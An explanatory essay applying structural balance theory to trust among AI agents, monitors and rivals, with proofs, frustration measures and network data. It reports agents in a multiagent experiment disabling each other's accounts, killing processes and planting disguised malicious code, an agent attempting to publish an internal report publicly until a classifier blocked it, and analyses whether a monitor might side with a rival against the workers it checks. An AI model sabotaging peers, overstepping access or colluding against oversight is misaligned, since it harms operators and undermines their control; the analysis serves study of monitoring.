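# Structural balance and relations of trust and distrust between AI systems

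## Trust and distrust between AI systems as a signed network

Structural balance theory, which belongs to social psychology and network science, studies which combinations of friendly and hostile relations are consistent. The psychologist Fritz Heider started it in 1946 with a short paper on how one person's likes and dislikes fit together. Ten years later, Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary at the University of Michigan restated it as a theory of groups. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) surveys its later applications to political polarization, markets and relations between states. The theory's central result is that a network whose relations are all consistent is either a single friendly group or two camps hostile to each other.

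AI systems now have relations that resemble trust and distrust. They share projects, check each other's work and bargain against each other for different owners. Structural balance theory predicts who will side with whom, and whether it holds for AI systems matters most when one checks another. Companies use one AI system to monitor another, and this works only if the monitor stays on the side of the people who set it up.

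### Agents, monitors and rivals

*Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of a web forum for AI agents, defines an agent as a system that runs on a large language model and can act toward a goal instead of only answering prompts. A common example is Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that reads a developer's files, writes code and runs commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), one team at Adobe uses it to build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries.

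A *monitor* is an AI system assigned to check the work of another AI system, the *monitored model*. Claude Code contains such a pair. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have run by default in "auto mode", in which a classifier examines each action before the agent carries it out. The classifier lets routine actions through and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking the user for permission. The classifier is itself a model. According to documentation from the March launch, quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a separate model reviews the conversation and decides whether the action matches the user's request.

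Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier stopped it. The company argues for having a model review such actions because people do it badly. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the vendor replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of them.

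A *rival* is an AI system whose assigned goal conflicts with another's. Corporate purchasing already has rivals, since agents negotiate supplier contracts, as the trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). A buyer's agent has reason to push the price down, and a seller's agent has reason to push it up. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market with Claude agents on both sides. For a week in December 2025, they haggled over the belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 deals without consulting the owners. The rivalry was mild, and usually only a few dollars were at stake. In parallel runs of the same market, a broken folding bike sold for $65 when a stronger model was the seller and $38 when a weaker one was.

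Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the other two. The agents soon treated each other as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out. In other runs, the agents reached a truce, wrote apologies, and asked a human to step in.

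In software, *trust* can mean one agent's observable readiness to rely on another without checking it. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a cooperative game in which checking a teammate's work cost a coin and relying on a wrong answer could be fatal. Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85% when they played with a consistently reliable teammate. *Distrust* is an active expectation that another agent will mislead or obstruct, rather than just a lack of trust. Two agents that have never met neither trust nor distrust each other.

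### Heider's four rules

Heider (1946), in *Attitudes and Cognitive Organization*, considered a person p, another person o, and a third item, either a thing or another person. The relation between any two of the three can be positive or negative. Positive relations include liking, admiring, owning something and having made it. Heider held that the three relations are balanced if all are positive, or if one is positive and two are negative. So p likes what a friend likes, p wants two friends to like each other, and p likes o for getting rid of something p dislikes.

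When relations are unbalanced, "forces" toward balance arise. Say p likes o, dislikes a book, and then learns that o wrote it. To restore balance, p can come to like the book, like o less, or find a reason to think somebody else wrote most of it. If p can do none of these, the tension remains.

For three persons the idea comes down to four familiar rules:

- A friend's friend is also a friend.
- A friend's enemy is an enemy.
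- An enemy's friend counts as an enemy too.
- An enemy's enemy counts as a friend.

Each rule determines a third relation from two others. If a friendly relation is +1 and a hostile one is −1, the third sign is the product of the other two. A *triad* (three agents and the links among them) is therefore balanced when its three signs multiply to +1. With one or three hostile relations, the product is −1 and the triad is unbalanced.

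The rule that the enemy of an enemy is a friend has less support than the other rules. Heider supported the definition by treating liking as a kind of sameness. If a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. If a equals b and b differs from c, then a differs from c. But if a differs from b and b differs from c, nothing follows about whether a equals c. This analogy is therefore consistent with three mutual enemies. Heider left that case out on psychological grounds, because it seemed "too indetermined" to make a good balance.

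Heider's 1946 paper describes relations only as one person, p, perceives them, so "o likes p" means that p thinks o likes p. Heider also saw that a shared liking can divide people, because envy or competition follows when p and o both want a thing that only one of them can own. Anthropic's three coding agents were in much the same position, since all three had to work on one program that could end up in only one language.

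### From one person's attitudes to a group

Cartwright and Harary (1956), in *Structural Balance*, drew people as points and their relations as lines marked plus or minus. Such a drawing is a *signed network*, a set of agents joined by positive or negative links. A loop is a chain of links that returns to its starting point, and they called a network *balanced* if every loop in it contains an even number of negative links. For a loop of three this is Heider's definition, but theirs covers networks of any size. Balance is then a property of the whole group, and no member needs to feel it or even know about it. Harary proved that a balanced network splits into at most two *camps*, which are groups with only positive links inside them and only negative links to outsiders.

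Cartwright and Harary also distinguished disliking from not liking, which earlier work had tended to treat as the same. They reanalyzed an experiment in which the psychologist N. Jordan asked people to imagine 64 three-way situations and rate how unpleasant each one felt. The situations that Jordan classed as balanced averaged 46, and those classed as unbalanced averaged 57. Jordan had counted "has no sort of bond or relationship with" as a negative relation, but Cartwright and Harary counted it as no link. When they set aside the situations that contained it, the balanced situations averaged 39 and the unbalanced ones 66, which widened the gap from 11 points to 27. The situations with a missing link averaged 51. Cartwright and Harary conceded that they could only guess how Jordan's subjects had filled in the relations that the experiment left unstated. Still, the distinction matters for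 AI agents, because most pairs of them have nothing to do with each other, and that should not be counted as hostility.

Cartwright and Harary thought that their definition of balance could describe communication networks, power structures and perhaps neural networks. They wrote that whether any such system tends toward balance was an empirical question. Seventy years later, Vaccario and colleagues find that the evidence for this tendency is strongest for single triads and weakest for whole systems. They also warn that "balanced" does not mean "harmonious", since a perfectly balanced society can be polarized.

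### Two workers, a monitor and a rival

In an example with four AI systems, two worker agents, A and B, write software for the same company and trust each other's code. A monitor, M, checks what both do. A rival, R, competes with both, say for the same contract or computing time. Nobody has arranged a relation between M and R, so that link is open.

Parts of this already exist. Anthropic had 45 agents search open-source software for security flaws and review each other's findings, while a separate arbiter agent decided which findings were new and valid. This setup would have all four roles if it included a competing team.

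The link between A and B is positive, and R's links to them are negative. M's are harder to call. Suppose for now that checking counts as negative, on the ground that M does not rely on the workers and acts on the expectation that they may do harm. Four agents form four triads:

| Triad | Known signs | If M and R are friends | If M and R are enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, M | A–B positive; A–M and B–M negative | balanced | balanced |
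| A, B, R | A–B positive; A–R and B–R negative | balanced | balanced |
| A, M, R | A–M and A–R negative | balanced | unbalanced |
| B, M, R | B–M and B–R negative | balanced | unbalanced |

With the other five links unchanged, the network is balanced only if M and R are friends. The theory therefore predicts that they will become friends, with A and B in one camp and M and R in the other.

This prediction is odd, because M and R may never have exchanged a message, and M's only reason to trust R is that R is at odds with the agents M checks. A company's auditor does not side with the company's competitors just because both cause trouble for the same two employees. One would also expect a monitor that caught R tampering with the workers' files to block R as well. The prediction depends on the rule that the enemy of an enemy is a friend, which does not follow from sameness alone. It also depends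 on counting M's checks as hostile. If they count as friendly, the same arithmetic puts M with the workers, against R.

### The argument in five premises

Generalizing from this small example to AI systems as a whole takes a longer argument, and each step could be true or false independently of the others.

1. **Relations between AI systems have a sign.** It must be possible to say of A and B, or of M and A, that the link is positive, negative or absent, and to say so on the basis of something the systems do.

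2. **The signs are mutual.** If M distrusts A, then A distrusts M. Standard balance theory considers only enmity that runs both ways, as *Collusion Relations and their Applications to Balance Theory* (2026) points out. Heider granted that p can like o without o liking p, but thought that people tend to make such feelings mutual. Cartwright and Harary did allow for links that run one way, and in their version a pair in which one likes and the other dislikes is already out of balance.

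3. **Agents revise their signs in response to third parties as the theory says.** M would have to change its conduct toward R because of how the two of them stand to A and B. Heider's people do this under the pressure of tension. In AI systems something else would have to produce the same adjustments, whether training, reward or a habit picked up from human text.

4. **Repeated revision ends in balance.** A link belongs to several triads at once, so a change that repairs one can break another. Start with M and R as enemies, which leaves two triads unbalanced: A, M, R and B, M, R. If the link between M and A now turns friendly, A, M, R comes into balance but A, B, M falls out of it, and the count is still two. A further change, to the link between M and B, balances the whole network, this time with M on the workers' side. The premise is that sequences like this one reach an end, and that the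 end is balance.

5. **A balanced division is a stable coalition.** A stable coalition is a group that no member or subgroup can leave to its own advantage. The definition of balance mentions only signs, with no costs or gains in it, so this premise has to supply the connection between the two.

The conclusion is that monitors, monitored models and rivals settle into lasting camps. In the example, if M's links to the workers stay negative, A and B would face a lasting alliance between the system that monitors them and the system that competes with them.

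## The theorem on when a network splits into two camps

The two camps in this conclusion follow from a theorem about signed networks. The theorem holds whether the network's members are people or programs, so it is the only part of the argument that needs no evidence from AI systems. Its proof is short and also gives a test that a reader can run by hand on a small network.

### The sign of a loop

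The sign of a loop is the product of the signs of its links, just as for a triad, so a loop has the sign +1 if it contains an even number of negative links. A network is balanced if every loop has the sign +1. A loop may not visit any agent twice, and all links here are mutual because one-way links need separate treatment.

Checking every loop soon becomes impractical as a network grows. Four agents with a link between every pair have seven loops. Cartwright and Harary list these as four triads and three loops that pass through all four agents. Ten agents with all 45 possible links have 556,014 loops.

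Harary found a much simpler condition. He proved it in 1953 and published it in *On the notion of balance of a signed graph* (1954), and his paper with Cartwright brought it to psychologists two years later:

> A network is balanced if and only if its agents can be split into two camps, with every positive link within a camp and every negative link between the camps.

One of the camps may be empty, which covers a group whose links are all positive.

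The theorem is an "if and only if" statement, so it makes two claims. The easier one to prove is that a network with two such camps is balanced. Each negative link leads from one camp to the other, and each positive link stays inside a camp. A walk around any loop ends where it began, so it must cross between the camps an even number of times. The loop therefore has an even number of negative links.

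### Balance implies camps when every pair has a link

The other claim is that a balanced network always has two such camps. Easley and Kleinberg (2010) prove it in *Positive and Negative Relationships* for complete networks, in which every pair of agents has a link.

Choose any agent and call it P. Put P and all its friends in camp X, and put all its enemies in camp Y. Since P has a link with everybody, this places every agent. It remains to check the links that do not involve P:

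- Two friends of P must be friends with each other. If they were enemies, they would form a triad with P that had exactly one negative link.
- Two enemies of P must also be friends with each other, because otherwise they and P would be three mutual enemies.
- A friend of P and an enemy of P must be enemies. If they were friends, the only negative link in their triad with P would be the one between P and its enemy.

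All the triads ruled out here have an odd number of negative links, so a balanced network contains none of them. X and Y are therefore camps in the required sense.

The proof uses only triads that include P, so testing a complete network of ten agents only requires checking the 36 triads around one agent, not the other 84. If every triad that includes a newcomer is balanced, then the whole network is balanced, including the part that was there before. So an agent that joins an unbalanced group and forms a link with every member will end up in at least one unbalanced triad, whichever friends and enemies it picks. Easley and Kleinberg set a case of this as an exercise, with three mutual enemies and a fourth person who wants to join them. The same would apply to a monitor that a company adds to an unbalanced team of agents. A newcomer to a balanced group can keep it balanced in exactly two ways,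 by joining one camp or the other.

### A test for networks with missing links

Most networks have gaps, and P may have no link with some of the other agents. We then assign agents to camps step by step, following the links that exist. The following test assumes that the network is connected, meaning that a chain of links joins any two agents.

1. Pick out enough links to connect all the agents, but without closing any loop. These links form a *spanning tree*. For n agents, it always has n − 1 links.
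2. Label any one agent X and walk outward along the tree. After a positive link, give the next agent the same label as the last one. After a negative link, switch to the other label, Y or X.
3. Check every link outside the tree. A positive link passes if its two ends have the same label, and a negative link passes if they have different labels.
4. If every link passes, the network is balanced and the labels are the camps. If any link fails, the network is unbalanced.

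The test works because the label switches at each negative link along the tree. Two agents therefore have the same label exactly when the tree route between them has an even number of negative links. A positive link between two such agents closes a loop with an even number of negative links, and a negative link closes a loop with an odd number. For agents with different labels, the reverse holds. A link therefore fails exactly when it forms an unbalanced loop with the tree route between its ends. A balanced network has no such loop, so all its links pass and the labels divide it into camps. This proves the theorem for every connected network. If a network has separate parts, the test applies to each part separately.

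Easley and Kleinberg give an example with five agents in a ring. The links 1–2 and 3–4 are positive, and 2–3, 4–5 and 5–1 are negative. If the tree contains every link except 5–1 and agent 1 is labeled X, then agent 2 is X, agents 3 and 4 are Y, and agent 5 is X. The remaining link, 5–1, is negative but joins two agents labeled X, so the network is unbalanced. If 4–5 were positive, agent 5 would be Y and the network would be balanced.

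The labels also determine the sign that each missing link would need to keep the network balanced. In the ring that passes, agents 3 and 5 have no link but are in the same camp, so a link between them would have to be positive. The other four missing links would have to be negative. Easley and Kleinberg show that this gives a second definition of balance, under which an incomplete network is balanced exactly when its missing links can be given signs that make every triad balanced. The prediction about the monitor M and the rival R in the last section likewise filled in the one link that nobody had arranged.

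Harary and the mathematician Jerald Kabell published a method for testing balance using spanning trees in *A simple algorithm to detect balance in signed graphs* (1980). The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of links, because the method checks each link once. *Discovering and Balancing Fundamental Cycles in Large Signed Graphs* (Alabandi, Tešić and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that finds and balances the loop closed by each link outside the spanning tree. It can handle real networks with billions of links on a single processor.

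The theorem is less informative when links are sparse. If a network has no loops, the tree includes every link, so none remains that could contradict the split into two camps. Cartwright and Harary call such a network "vacuously" balanced. For example, if a monitor checks fifty agents that have no links to each other, the network is balanced whatever the fifty signs are, so we learn nothing from finding it balanced. Balance constrains the signs only where the agents are also linked to each other.

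In an incomplete network, a camp is not necessarily an alliance, because its members may be strangers. For example, a ring of four agents in which all neighbors are enemies has four negative links, an even number, so it is balanced. Each camp is a pair of opposite agents, who have no link and may never have heard of each other.

### When triads are enough

Checking every triad is enough to tell whether a complete network is balanced, but not when links are missing. Suppose a planner, a coder, a tester and a deployer pass work around a ring. Each trusts both its neighbors, except that the deployer and the planner distrust each other. No three of these agents are all linked to one another, so there are no triads, and somebody who checked only triads would find nothing wrong. But the network is unbalanced, because its only loop has one negative link. The labeling test shows this because the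 positive links give all four agents the label X, while the negative link requires the deployer and the planner to have different labels.

Adding a link between the planner and the tester cuts the ring into two triads. If the new link is positive, the triad of planner, tester and deployer has exactly one negative link and is unbalanced. If it is negative, that triad is balanced, but the triad of planner, coder and tester now has one negative link and is unbalanced. One of the two is always unbalanced because the new link belongs to both triads. When their products are multiplied, its sign appears twice and cancels, which leaves the negative sign of the original ring. In a complete network, every longer loop can be cut into triads this way, so an unbalanced loop of any length must contain at least one unbalanced triad.

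Long loops may not matter much in practice. Cartwright and Harary thought it would make no difference to a large group whether a loop of a hundred members was balanced, and they defined a looser kind of balance that ignores loops above a chosen length. This looser balance doesn't guarantee that a network splits into two camps. A ring of a hundred agents with a single negative link counts as balanced if loops that long are ignored, but no division into two camps fits all the signs.

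Even in complete networks, a few triads will usually be unbalanced. Easley and Kleinberg prove a version of the theorem for this case. If at least 99.9% of the triads in a complete network are balanced, then one of two things is true:

- At least 90% of the agents form a group in which at least 90% of the pairs are friends.
- The agents divide into two groups, with at least 90% of the links inside each group positive and at least 90% of the links between them negative.

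The proof again splits the network into the friends and enemies of one agent, but now chooses an agent that belongs to no more than the average number of unbalanced triads. At least one such agent always exists. Each link with the wrong sign for this split forms an unbalanced triad with the chosen agent, which limits the number of such links.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the share of unbalanced triads grows. If that share is ε, which must be below one eighth, the theorem allows a share of exceptions equal to the cube root of ε. With 1% of triads unbalanced, the 90% in the statement becomes 78%, and with 5% it becomes 63%. Easley and Kleinberg note that some networks do essentially no better than this. A network with 95% of its triads in balance may still have two clear camps, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

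### How few sign patterns are balanced

The theorem also makes it easy to count the balanced patterns. A complete network of n agents has n(n−1)/2 links, each positive or negative, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of signs. Every balanced pattern corresponds to one division into two camps. There are 2^n ways to label n agents X or Y, but swapping the two labels everywhere gives the same division, so there are 2^(n−1) balanced patterns.

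For four agents, 8 of the 64 possible patterns of friendly and hostile links are balanced. In one, all four agents are friends. In four of them, one agent stands alone against the other three, and in the remaining three, the agents form two opposing pairs. Harary and Kabell (1981), in *Counting Balanced Signed Graphs Using Marked Graphs*, also count balanced patterns using signs on the agents instead of the links.

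| Agents | Links | Possible patterns | Balanced patterns | Share balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 8 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 1 in 64 |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 32 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 512 | 1 in about 69 billion |

The share falls so fast because the n − 1 links of the spanning tree can have any signs, but in a balanced network they determine the sign of every other link. If each sign were a fair coin toss, each link outside the tree would halve the chance of balance. The same holds for incomplete networks, as long as they are connected.

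A balanced triad is weak evidence of anything, since half of the possible sign patterns for three agents are balanced. Exact balance among ten agents, all linked to each other, would be very unlikely if coin tosses decided the signs. But real signs are seldom like coin tosses. If each link among four agents has a 90% chance of being positive, the network is balanced about 53% of the time, nearly always because all six links are positive.

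### The camps of A, B, M and R

If M's checks count as negative, A–B is the only positive link among the known links in the last section's example. With the three links from A as the tree and A labeled X, B is also X, and M and R are both Y. The links B–M and B–R are negative and join different labels, so they pass. The remaining link, M–R, joins two agents labeled Y. If it is positive, it passes, and the camps are {A, B} and {M, R}.

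If M and R are enemies, the link fails. Two of the three loops through all four agents are then unbalanced, along with the two triads that contain both M and R. Every link among four agents belongs to two of the four triads, so changing its sign changes whether each of those two is balanced. Four agents with all their links can therefore have only zero, two or four unbalanced triads.

Another theorem of Harary's makes it clearer what this inconsistency might mean in practice. It states that a network is balanced exactly when, for any two agents, all routes between them have the same sign. Cartwright and Harary illustrate it with influence. If people come to agree with their friends and disagree with their enemies, then in a balanced group one person's opinion has the same effect on another, whichever route it travels. Suppose that, among the four AI systems, A recommends a software library.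 R hears this directly from A, an enemy, and rejects the library. M also rejects it. If R and M are friends, M's view gives R another reason to reject the library. If they are enemies, M's view gives R a reason to accept it, so the two routes have opposite effects on R.

All this assumes that agents reverse the opinions they receive from those they distrust. An agent can instead ignore a source it distrusts, and then R has no conflict to resolve.

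The theorem is about signs as they stand at one moment, and nothing in it concerns whether they will change. When M and R are enemies, several changes would bring the network into balance:

- M and R could become friends, which gives the camps {A, B} and {M, R}.
- M could become friends with both workers, leaving R alone.
- R could become friends with both workers, leaving M alone.

A company that relies on M would care a great deal which of these happened. Under the theorem, they are all equally balanced, and the network can also stay as it is. A balanced network need not last either. Easley and Kleinberg reproduce an example from the physicists Antal, Krapivsky and Redner, in which the alliances of six European powers had become balanced by 1907, with Britain, France and Russia on one side and Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy on the other. In 1915 Italy went to war against Austria-Hungary.

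### Weak balance and three mutual enemies

The network in which M and R are enemies can naturally be described as having three camps: the two workers, the monitor and the rival. Harary's theorem allows at most two. In 1967, the sociologist James Davis proposed a looser condition that allows more. A network is *weakly balanced* if no loop in it has exactly one negative link. Davis proved that a network is weakly balanced if and only if its agents can be divided into any number of camps, with all positive links inside camps and all negative links between them.

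The proof is easier than the one for two camps. Two agents belong to the same group if a chain of positive links connects them, so all positive links lie inside groups. A negative link between two members of a group would form a loop with the positive chain between them, and that loop would have exactly one negative link. A weakly balanced network has no such loop, so all its negative links run between groups, and the groups are camps. Conversely, if a loop in a network with such camps had exactly one negative link, its positive links would place all its agents in one camp. The negative link would then lie inside that camp, which is impossible because negative links run only between camps.

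This can also be tested by hand by circling each group of agents connected by positive links. The network fails if any circle contains a negative link. The ring of five agents that failed the two-camp test passes this one, with the camps {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. The ring of planner, coder, tester and deployer fails both tests.

When M and R are enemies, the only positive link among the four AI systems is the one between A and B. No negative link lies inside any of the groups {A, B}, {M} and {R}, so the network is weakly balanced with three camps. If M and R are friends, it is weakly balanced with two. Weak balance therefore allows M and R to be either friends or enemies as long as M's links to the workers are negative. It still rules out M being friends with A and an enemy of B while A and B are friends. If M's links to the workers are positive, M and R must be enemies under either version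 of the theory.

In a complete network, the two versions of balance can differ only on triads of three mutual enemies. Under both versions, a triad with zero or two negative links is classified as balanced and a triad with one as unbalanced. A triad with three is unbalanced under the first version because three is odd, but it is weakly balanced because weak balance rules out only triads with exactly one negative link. Heider's comparison of liking with sameness did not settle this case. Taken literally, with friends in the same camp and enemies in different ones, the comparison gives weak balance. The enemy of an enemy has to be a friend only when there are just two camps.

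*Collusion Relations and their Applications to Balance Theory* proves another way to state the difference between weak balance and balance. It counts each agent as its own friend. A complete network is then weakly balanced exactly when any two agents that share one friend share all their friends. For the network to be balanced, any two agents that share one enemy must also share all their enemies. Three mutual enemies cannot meet this condition. Any two of them share the third as an enemy, so they would have to share all their enemies, which would make each its own enemy.

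A large network can be balanced under one version of the definition and unbalanced under the other. Another exercise in Easley and Kleinberg has three villages of 30 people each, in which everybody is friends with everyone in their own village and an enemy of everyone in the other two. This network is weakly balanced. Under the original definition, however, any triad with one person from each village is unbalanced, because all three are mutual enemies. There are 27,000 such triads, or 23% of the total.

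Davis argued for the looser version because the pressures differ in strength. Somebody whose two friends are at odds may try to reconcile them. Three mutual enemies are under less pressure to change, since any two could team up against the third but may never do so. M, R and any worker are in this position, so M can go on distrusting everyone without contradiction.

The reason for the distrust also matters. Easley and Kleinberg discuss Epinions, a website where people reviewed products and could mark other reviewers as trusted or distrusted. Among people who reviewed political books, distrust might reflect political disagreement. If one reviewer distrusted a second, who distrusted a third, the first and third might well be on the same side. Among people who reviewed electronics, distrust might mean that a reviewer thought the other person knew less. If Ann thinks she knows more than Bob,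 and Bob thinks he knows more than Carl, Ann has even more reason to distrust Carl. A monitor may likewise distrust a worker because it expects deception or because it expects mistakes. If it expects mistakes, M has no reason to trust R just because R is at odds with the same worker.

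## Measuring how balanced a network is

Harary's theorem classifies networks as either balanced or unbalanced, and few sizable real networks are exactly balanced. The third and fourth premises of the argument concern a tendency toward balance, so testing them requires a measure of how close a network is to balance and an estimate of how close it would be by chance.

### The share of balanced triads

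The simplest measure is the share of triads that are balanced. In the example of A, B, M and R, two of the four triads are balanced when the monitor M and the rival R are enemies, so the share is 50%.

A computer can find this share without listing the triads, using a formula that Vaccario and colleagues give. Write the signs in a square table S with a row and a column for each agent, and enter 0 where two agents have no link. Then:

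share = ½ × (1 + Tr(S³) / Tr(|S|³))

|S| is the same table without its minus signs, and Tr is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. Tr(S³) is therefore the sum of the sign products of all three-step round trips. Each triad allows six such trips, one in each direction from each member. In the example, the two balanced triads contribute +12 and the two unbalanced ones −12, so Tr(S³) is 0, Tr(|S|³) is 24 and the share of balanced triads is ½.

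Cartwright and Harary proposed counting loops of every length instead. Three of the example's seven loops are balanced, so it scores 43%. In larger networks, long loops far outnumber short ones, and Vaccario and colleagues warn that the score drifts toward an uninformative middle value. Later measures give long loops less weight, but researchers have not agreed on how much less.

### The frustration index

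The *frustration index* is the smallest number of sign changes that would make a network balanced. By Harary's theorem, we can find it by trying every division into two camps and counting the misplaced links, which are positive links between the camps and negative links inside them. Four agents allow eight divisions, including the one that puts everybody in the same camp:

| Division, with M and R as enemies | Misplaced links | Number |
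|---|---|---|
| {A, B} and {M, R} | M–R | 1 |
| {A, B, M} and {R} | A–M, B–M | 2 |
| {A, B, R} and {M} | A–R, B–R | 2 |
| {A, M} and {B, R} | A–B, A–M, B–R | 3 |
| {A, R} and {B, M} | A–B, A–R, B–M | 3 |
| {A} and {B, M, R} | A–B, B–M, B–R, M–R | 4 |
| {B} and {A, M, R} | A–B, A–M, A–R, M–R | 4 |
| {A, B, M, R} | all except A–B | 5 |

The frustration index is 1, because a friendship between M and R would balance the whole network. Bringing M over to the workers' side would also balance it, but would take two changes. The index counts only changes of sign, though, and a company might find those two far easier to make than the one.

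The eight numbers average three, which is half the number of links. The average is half the number of links in any network, because each link is misplaced in exactly half of the divisions. The best division can't be worse than the average, so the frustration index is never more than half the number of links. Researchers use this limit to put networks of different sizes on one scale, from 1 for a balanced network down to 0. The score is 1 − 2L/m, where L is the index and m is the number of links. In the example, it is 0.67.

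The version of the index for weak balance allows more than two camps. In the example it is 0, because the network is weakly balanced.

### When the two measures disagree

Suppose that two planning agents distrust each other, and that six coding agents each trust both planners but have no links among themselves. Each coder forms a triad with the planners, and all six triads share the one negative link. The share of balanced triads is 0%, but the frustration index is only 1, because changing the link between the planners to trust would balance every triad. Both values would be the same with a hundred coders. Vaccario and colleagues call such a network a link star. They contrast it with a network whose triads share no links, where a separate link must change to balance each unbalanced triad, so the frustration index equals the number of unbalanced triads.

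The frustration index can also detect imbalance in a network with no triads. The ring of planner, coder, tester and deployer in the last section has a frustration index of 1, but its share of balanced triads is undefined.

Vaccario and colleagues compare the triad share to the view of a short-sighted observer, and the frustration index to that of a planner who knows the whole network and can pick the best repair. A coder in the link star sees only that the two agents it trusts are at odds. It could balance its own triad by starting to distrust one of them. If all six coders did this, balancing the network would take six changes instead of one and would leave it split into two hostile camps. The frustration index can therefore be low even when agents acting on what they see would never make the repair that needs the fewest changes. The index is more useful to a company that can rewrite its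 agents' instructions.

### Why the frustration index is hard to compute

The labeling test in the last section quickly shows whether the frustration index is zero, but finding its exact value is much harder. Ten agents can be divided into two camps in 512 ways, and forty in about 550 billion. The number of links that fail the labeling test is only an upper limit on the index, and it depends on which tree the test uses. In the link star, six links fail if the tree is made of one planner's links to all the other agents, but only one fails if the tree avoids the hostile link.

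Aref, Mason and Wilson (2016), in *An Exact Method for Computing the Frustration Index in Signed Networks*, explain why a general shortcut is unlikely. If every link is negative, finding the index amounts to splitting the agents into two groups with as many links as possible between them. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast method. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, it is NP-hard even to find an estimate guaranteed to be within a fixed factor of the true value. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, along with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs.

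These results describe the worst cases, and real networks are often easier to measure. Aref and colleagues computed exact values for real networks with over 15,000 links in less than a minute on inexpensive hardware. According to Vaccario and colleagues, exact methods can now handle about 100,000 links. The 45 agents in Anthropic's search for security flaws could have at most 990 links among them, so computing exact values should rarely be a problem for teams of that size.

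### How much balance chance produces

A triad is balanced if it has no negative links or two. If each link is positive with probability p, independently of the others, all three links are positive with probability p³. Exactly two are negative with probability 3p(1−p)², because any of the three links can be the positive one. The share of triads that chance alone balances is therefore:

p³ + 3p(1−p)²

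At p = 0.8, the balanced share of triads is 0.512 + 0.096, or about 61%. The weakly balanced share is 1 − 3p²(1−p), since weak balance rules out only triads with exactly one negative link.

| Positive links | Triads with three positive links | Balanced triads | Weakly balanced triads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 39% | 90% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% | 63% |
| 70% | 34% | 53% | 56% |
| 80% | 51% | 61% | 62% |
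| 90% | 73% | 76% | 76% |

A mostly friendly group of AI agents will look fairly balanced even if no agent considers third parties, simply because many of its triads will contain only positive ties. A mostly hostile group of rivals will likewise look weakly balanced, because many of its triads will contain only negative ties, which weak balance allows.

To allow for this, researchers compare a network with a *null model*, a randomized version that keeps some of its features. One common null model keeps all the links in place and shuffles their signs. In a group of ten agents with all 45 possible links, nine of them negative, shuffling the signs leaves 71 of the 120 triads balanced on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. A real group with 75 balanced triads would be unremarkable, but one with 90 would be more than four standard deviations above the average.

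### Agents that have more enemies than others

Shuffling treats all agents as equally likely to have enemies, which is a poor assumption for AI systems with assigned roles. Suppose the nine negative links all belong to one monitor, which is instructed to distrust the other nine agents, and those nine trust each other. All 120 triads are then balanced, about twelve standard deviations more than shuffling would produce. But all of this balance comes from the monitor's instructions, since no agent has adjusted its relations in response to a third party.

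A stricter null model also keeps each agent's number of positive and negative links. Only one arrangement of signs gives the monitor nine negative links and every other agent one. The randomized network is therefore identical to the real one, so the real network has no excess balance under this model.

The choice of null model also affects the comparison between weak balance and Harary's original version, which researchers call strong balance. Suppose a second monitor replaces one of the nine workers and distrusts everybody, including the first monitor. The two monitors now form a triad of three mutual enemies with each of the eight workers. Shuffling the signs would give about six such triads, so eight looks slightly higher than chance, which would count against strong balance because it treats these triads as unbalanced. But if the shuffle preserves each agent's numbers of trust and distrust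 ties, the expected count is exactly eight.

### What human networks show

The same reversal appears in data on people and states. *Testing structural balance theories in heterogeneous signed networks* (Gallo, Garlaschelli and colleagues, 2024) covers alliances and conflicts between countries from 1946 to 1997 and relations among about 300,000 players of an online game. It also covers New Guinean tribes, novices in a monastery, US senators and the users of two Bitcoin trading platforms. Between half and nearly all of the links were positive, depending on the network and the year.

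When Gallo and colleagues kept the links in place and gave each the same chance of being positive, only triads with exactly one negative link were clearly rarer than chance, as weak balance predicts. When they let each member keep its own tendency toward friendly or hostile links, triads of three mutual enemies also became rarer than chance, as strong balance predicts. The evidence was very strong for the online game and much weaker for countries. In three gene-regulatory networks, where a link means that one gene activates or inhibits another, unbalanced patterns were more common than chance.

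The two null models also led to different numbers of groups among countries. Gallo and colleagues divided the countries into two to ten groups. Under the null model that accounts for each country's individual tendencies, two groups always left the smallest share of links misplaced. Under the model that uses a common rate for all countries, the best number was larger than two, but no number stood out.

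Hao and Kovács (2024), in *Proper network randomization is key to assessing social balance*, tested the null models themselves. They constructed a network of 120,000 members in two perfect camps, so that it was strongly balanced by design. Sign shuffling failed to recognize it, because triads with two negative links came out as rarer than chance. A null model that kept the links in place and matched each member's average number of positive and negative links gave the right answer. Hao and Kovács then applied this model to five real networks and found strong balance among the triads of all five. The last column here applies the chance formula to their data:

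| Network | Members | Links | Positive links | Triads balanced by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slashdot (technology news site) | 82,052 | 498,527 | 76% | 57% |
| US Congress, 2005 | 219 | 520 | 80% | 60% |
| Bitcoin Alpha (trading platform) | 3,766 | 13,872 | 92% | 79% |
| Bitcoin OTC (trading platform) | 5,857 | 21,131 | 86% | 69% |
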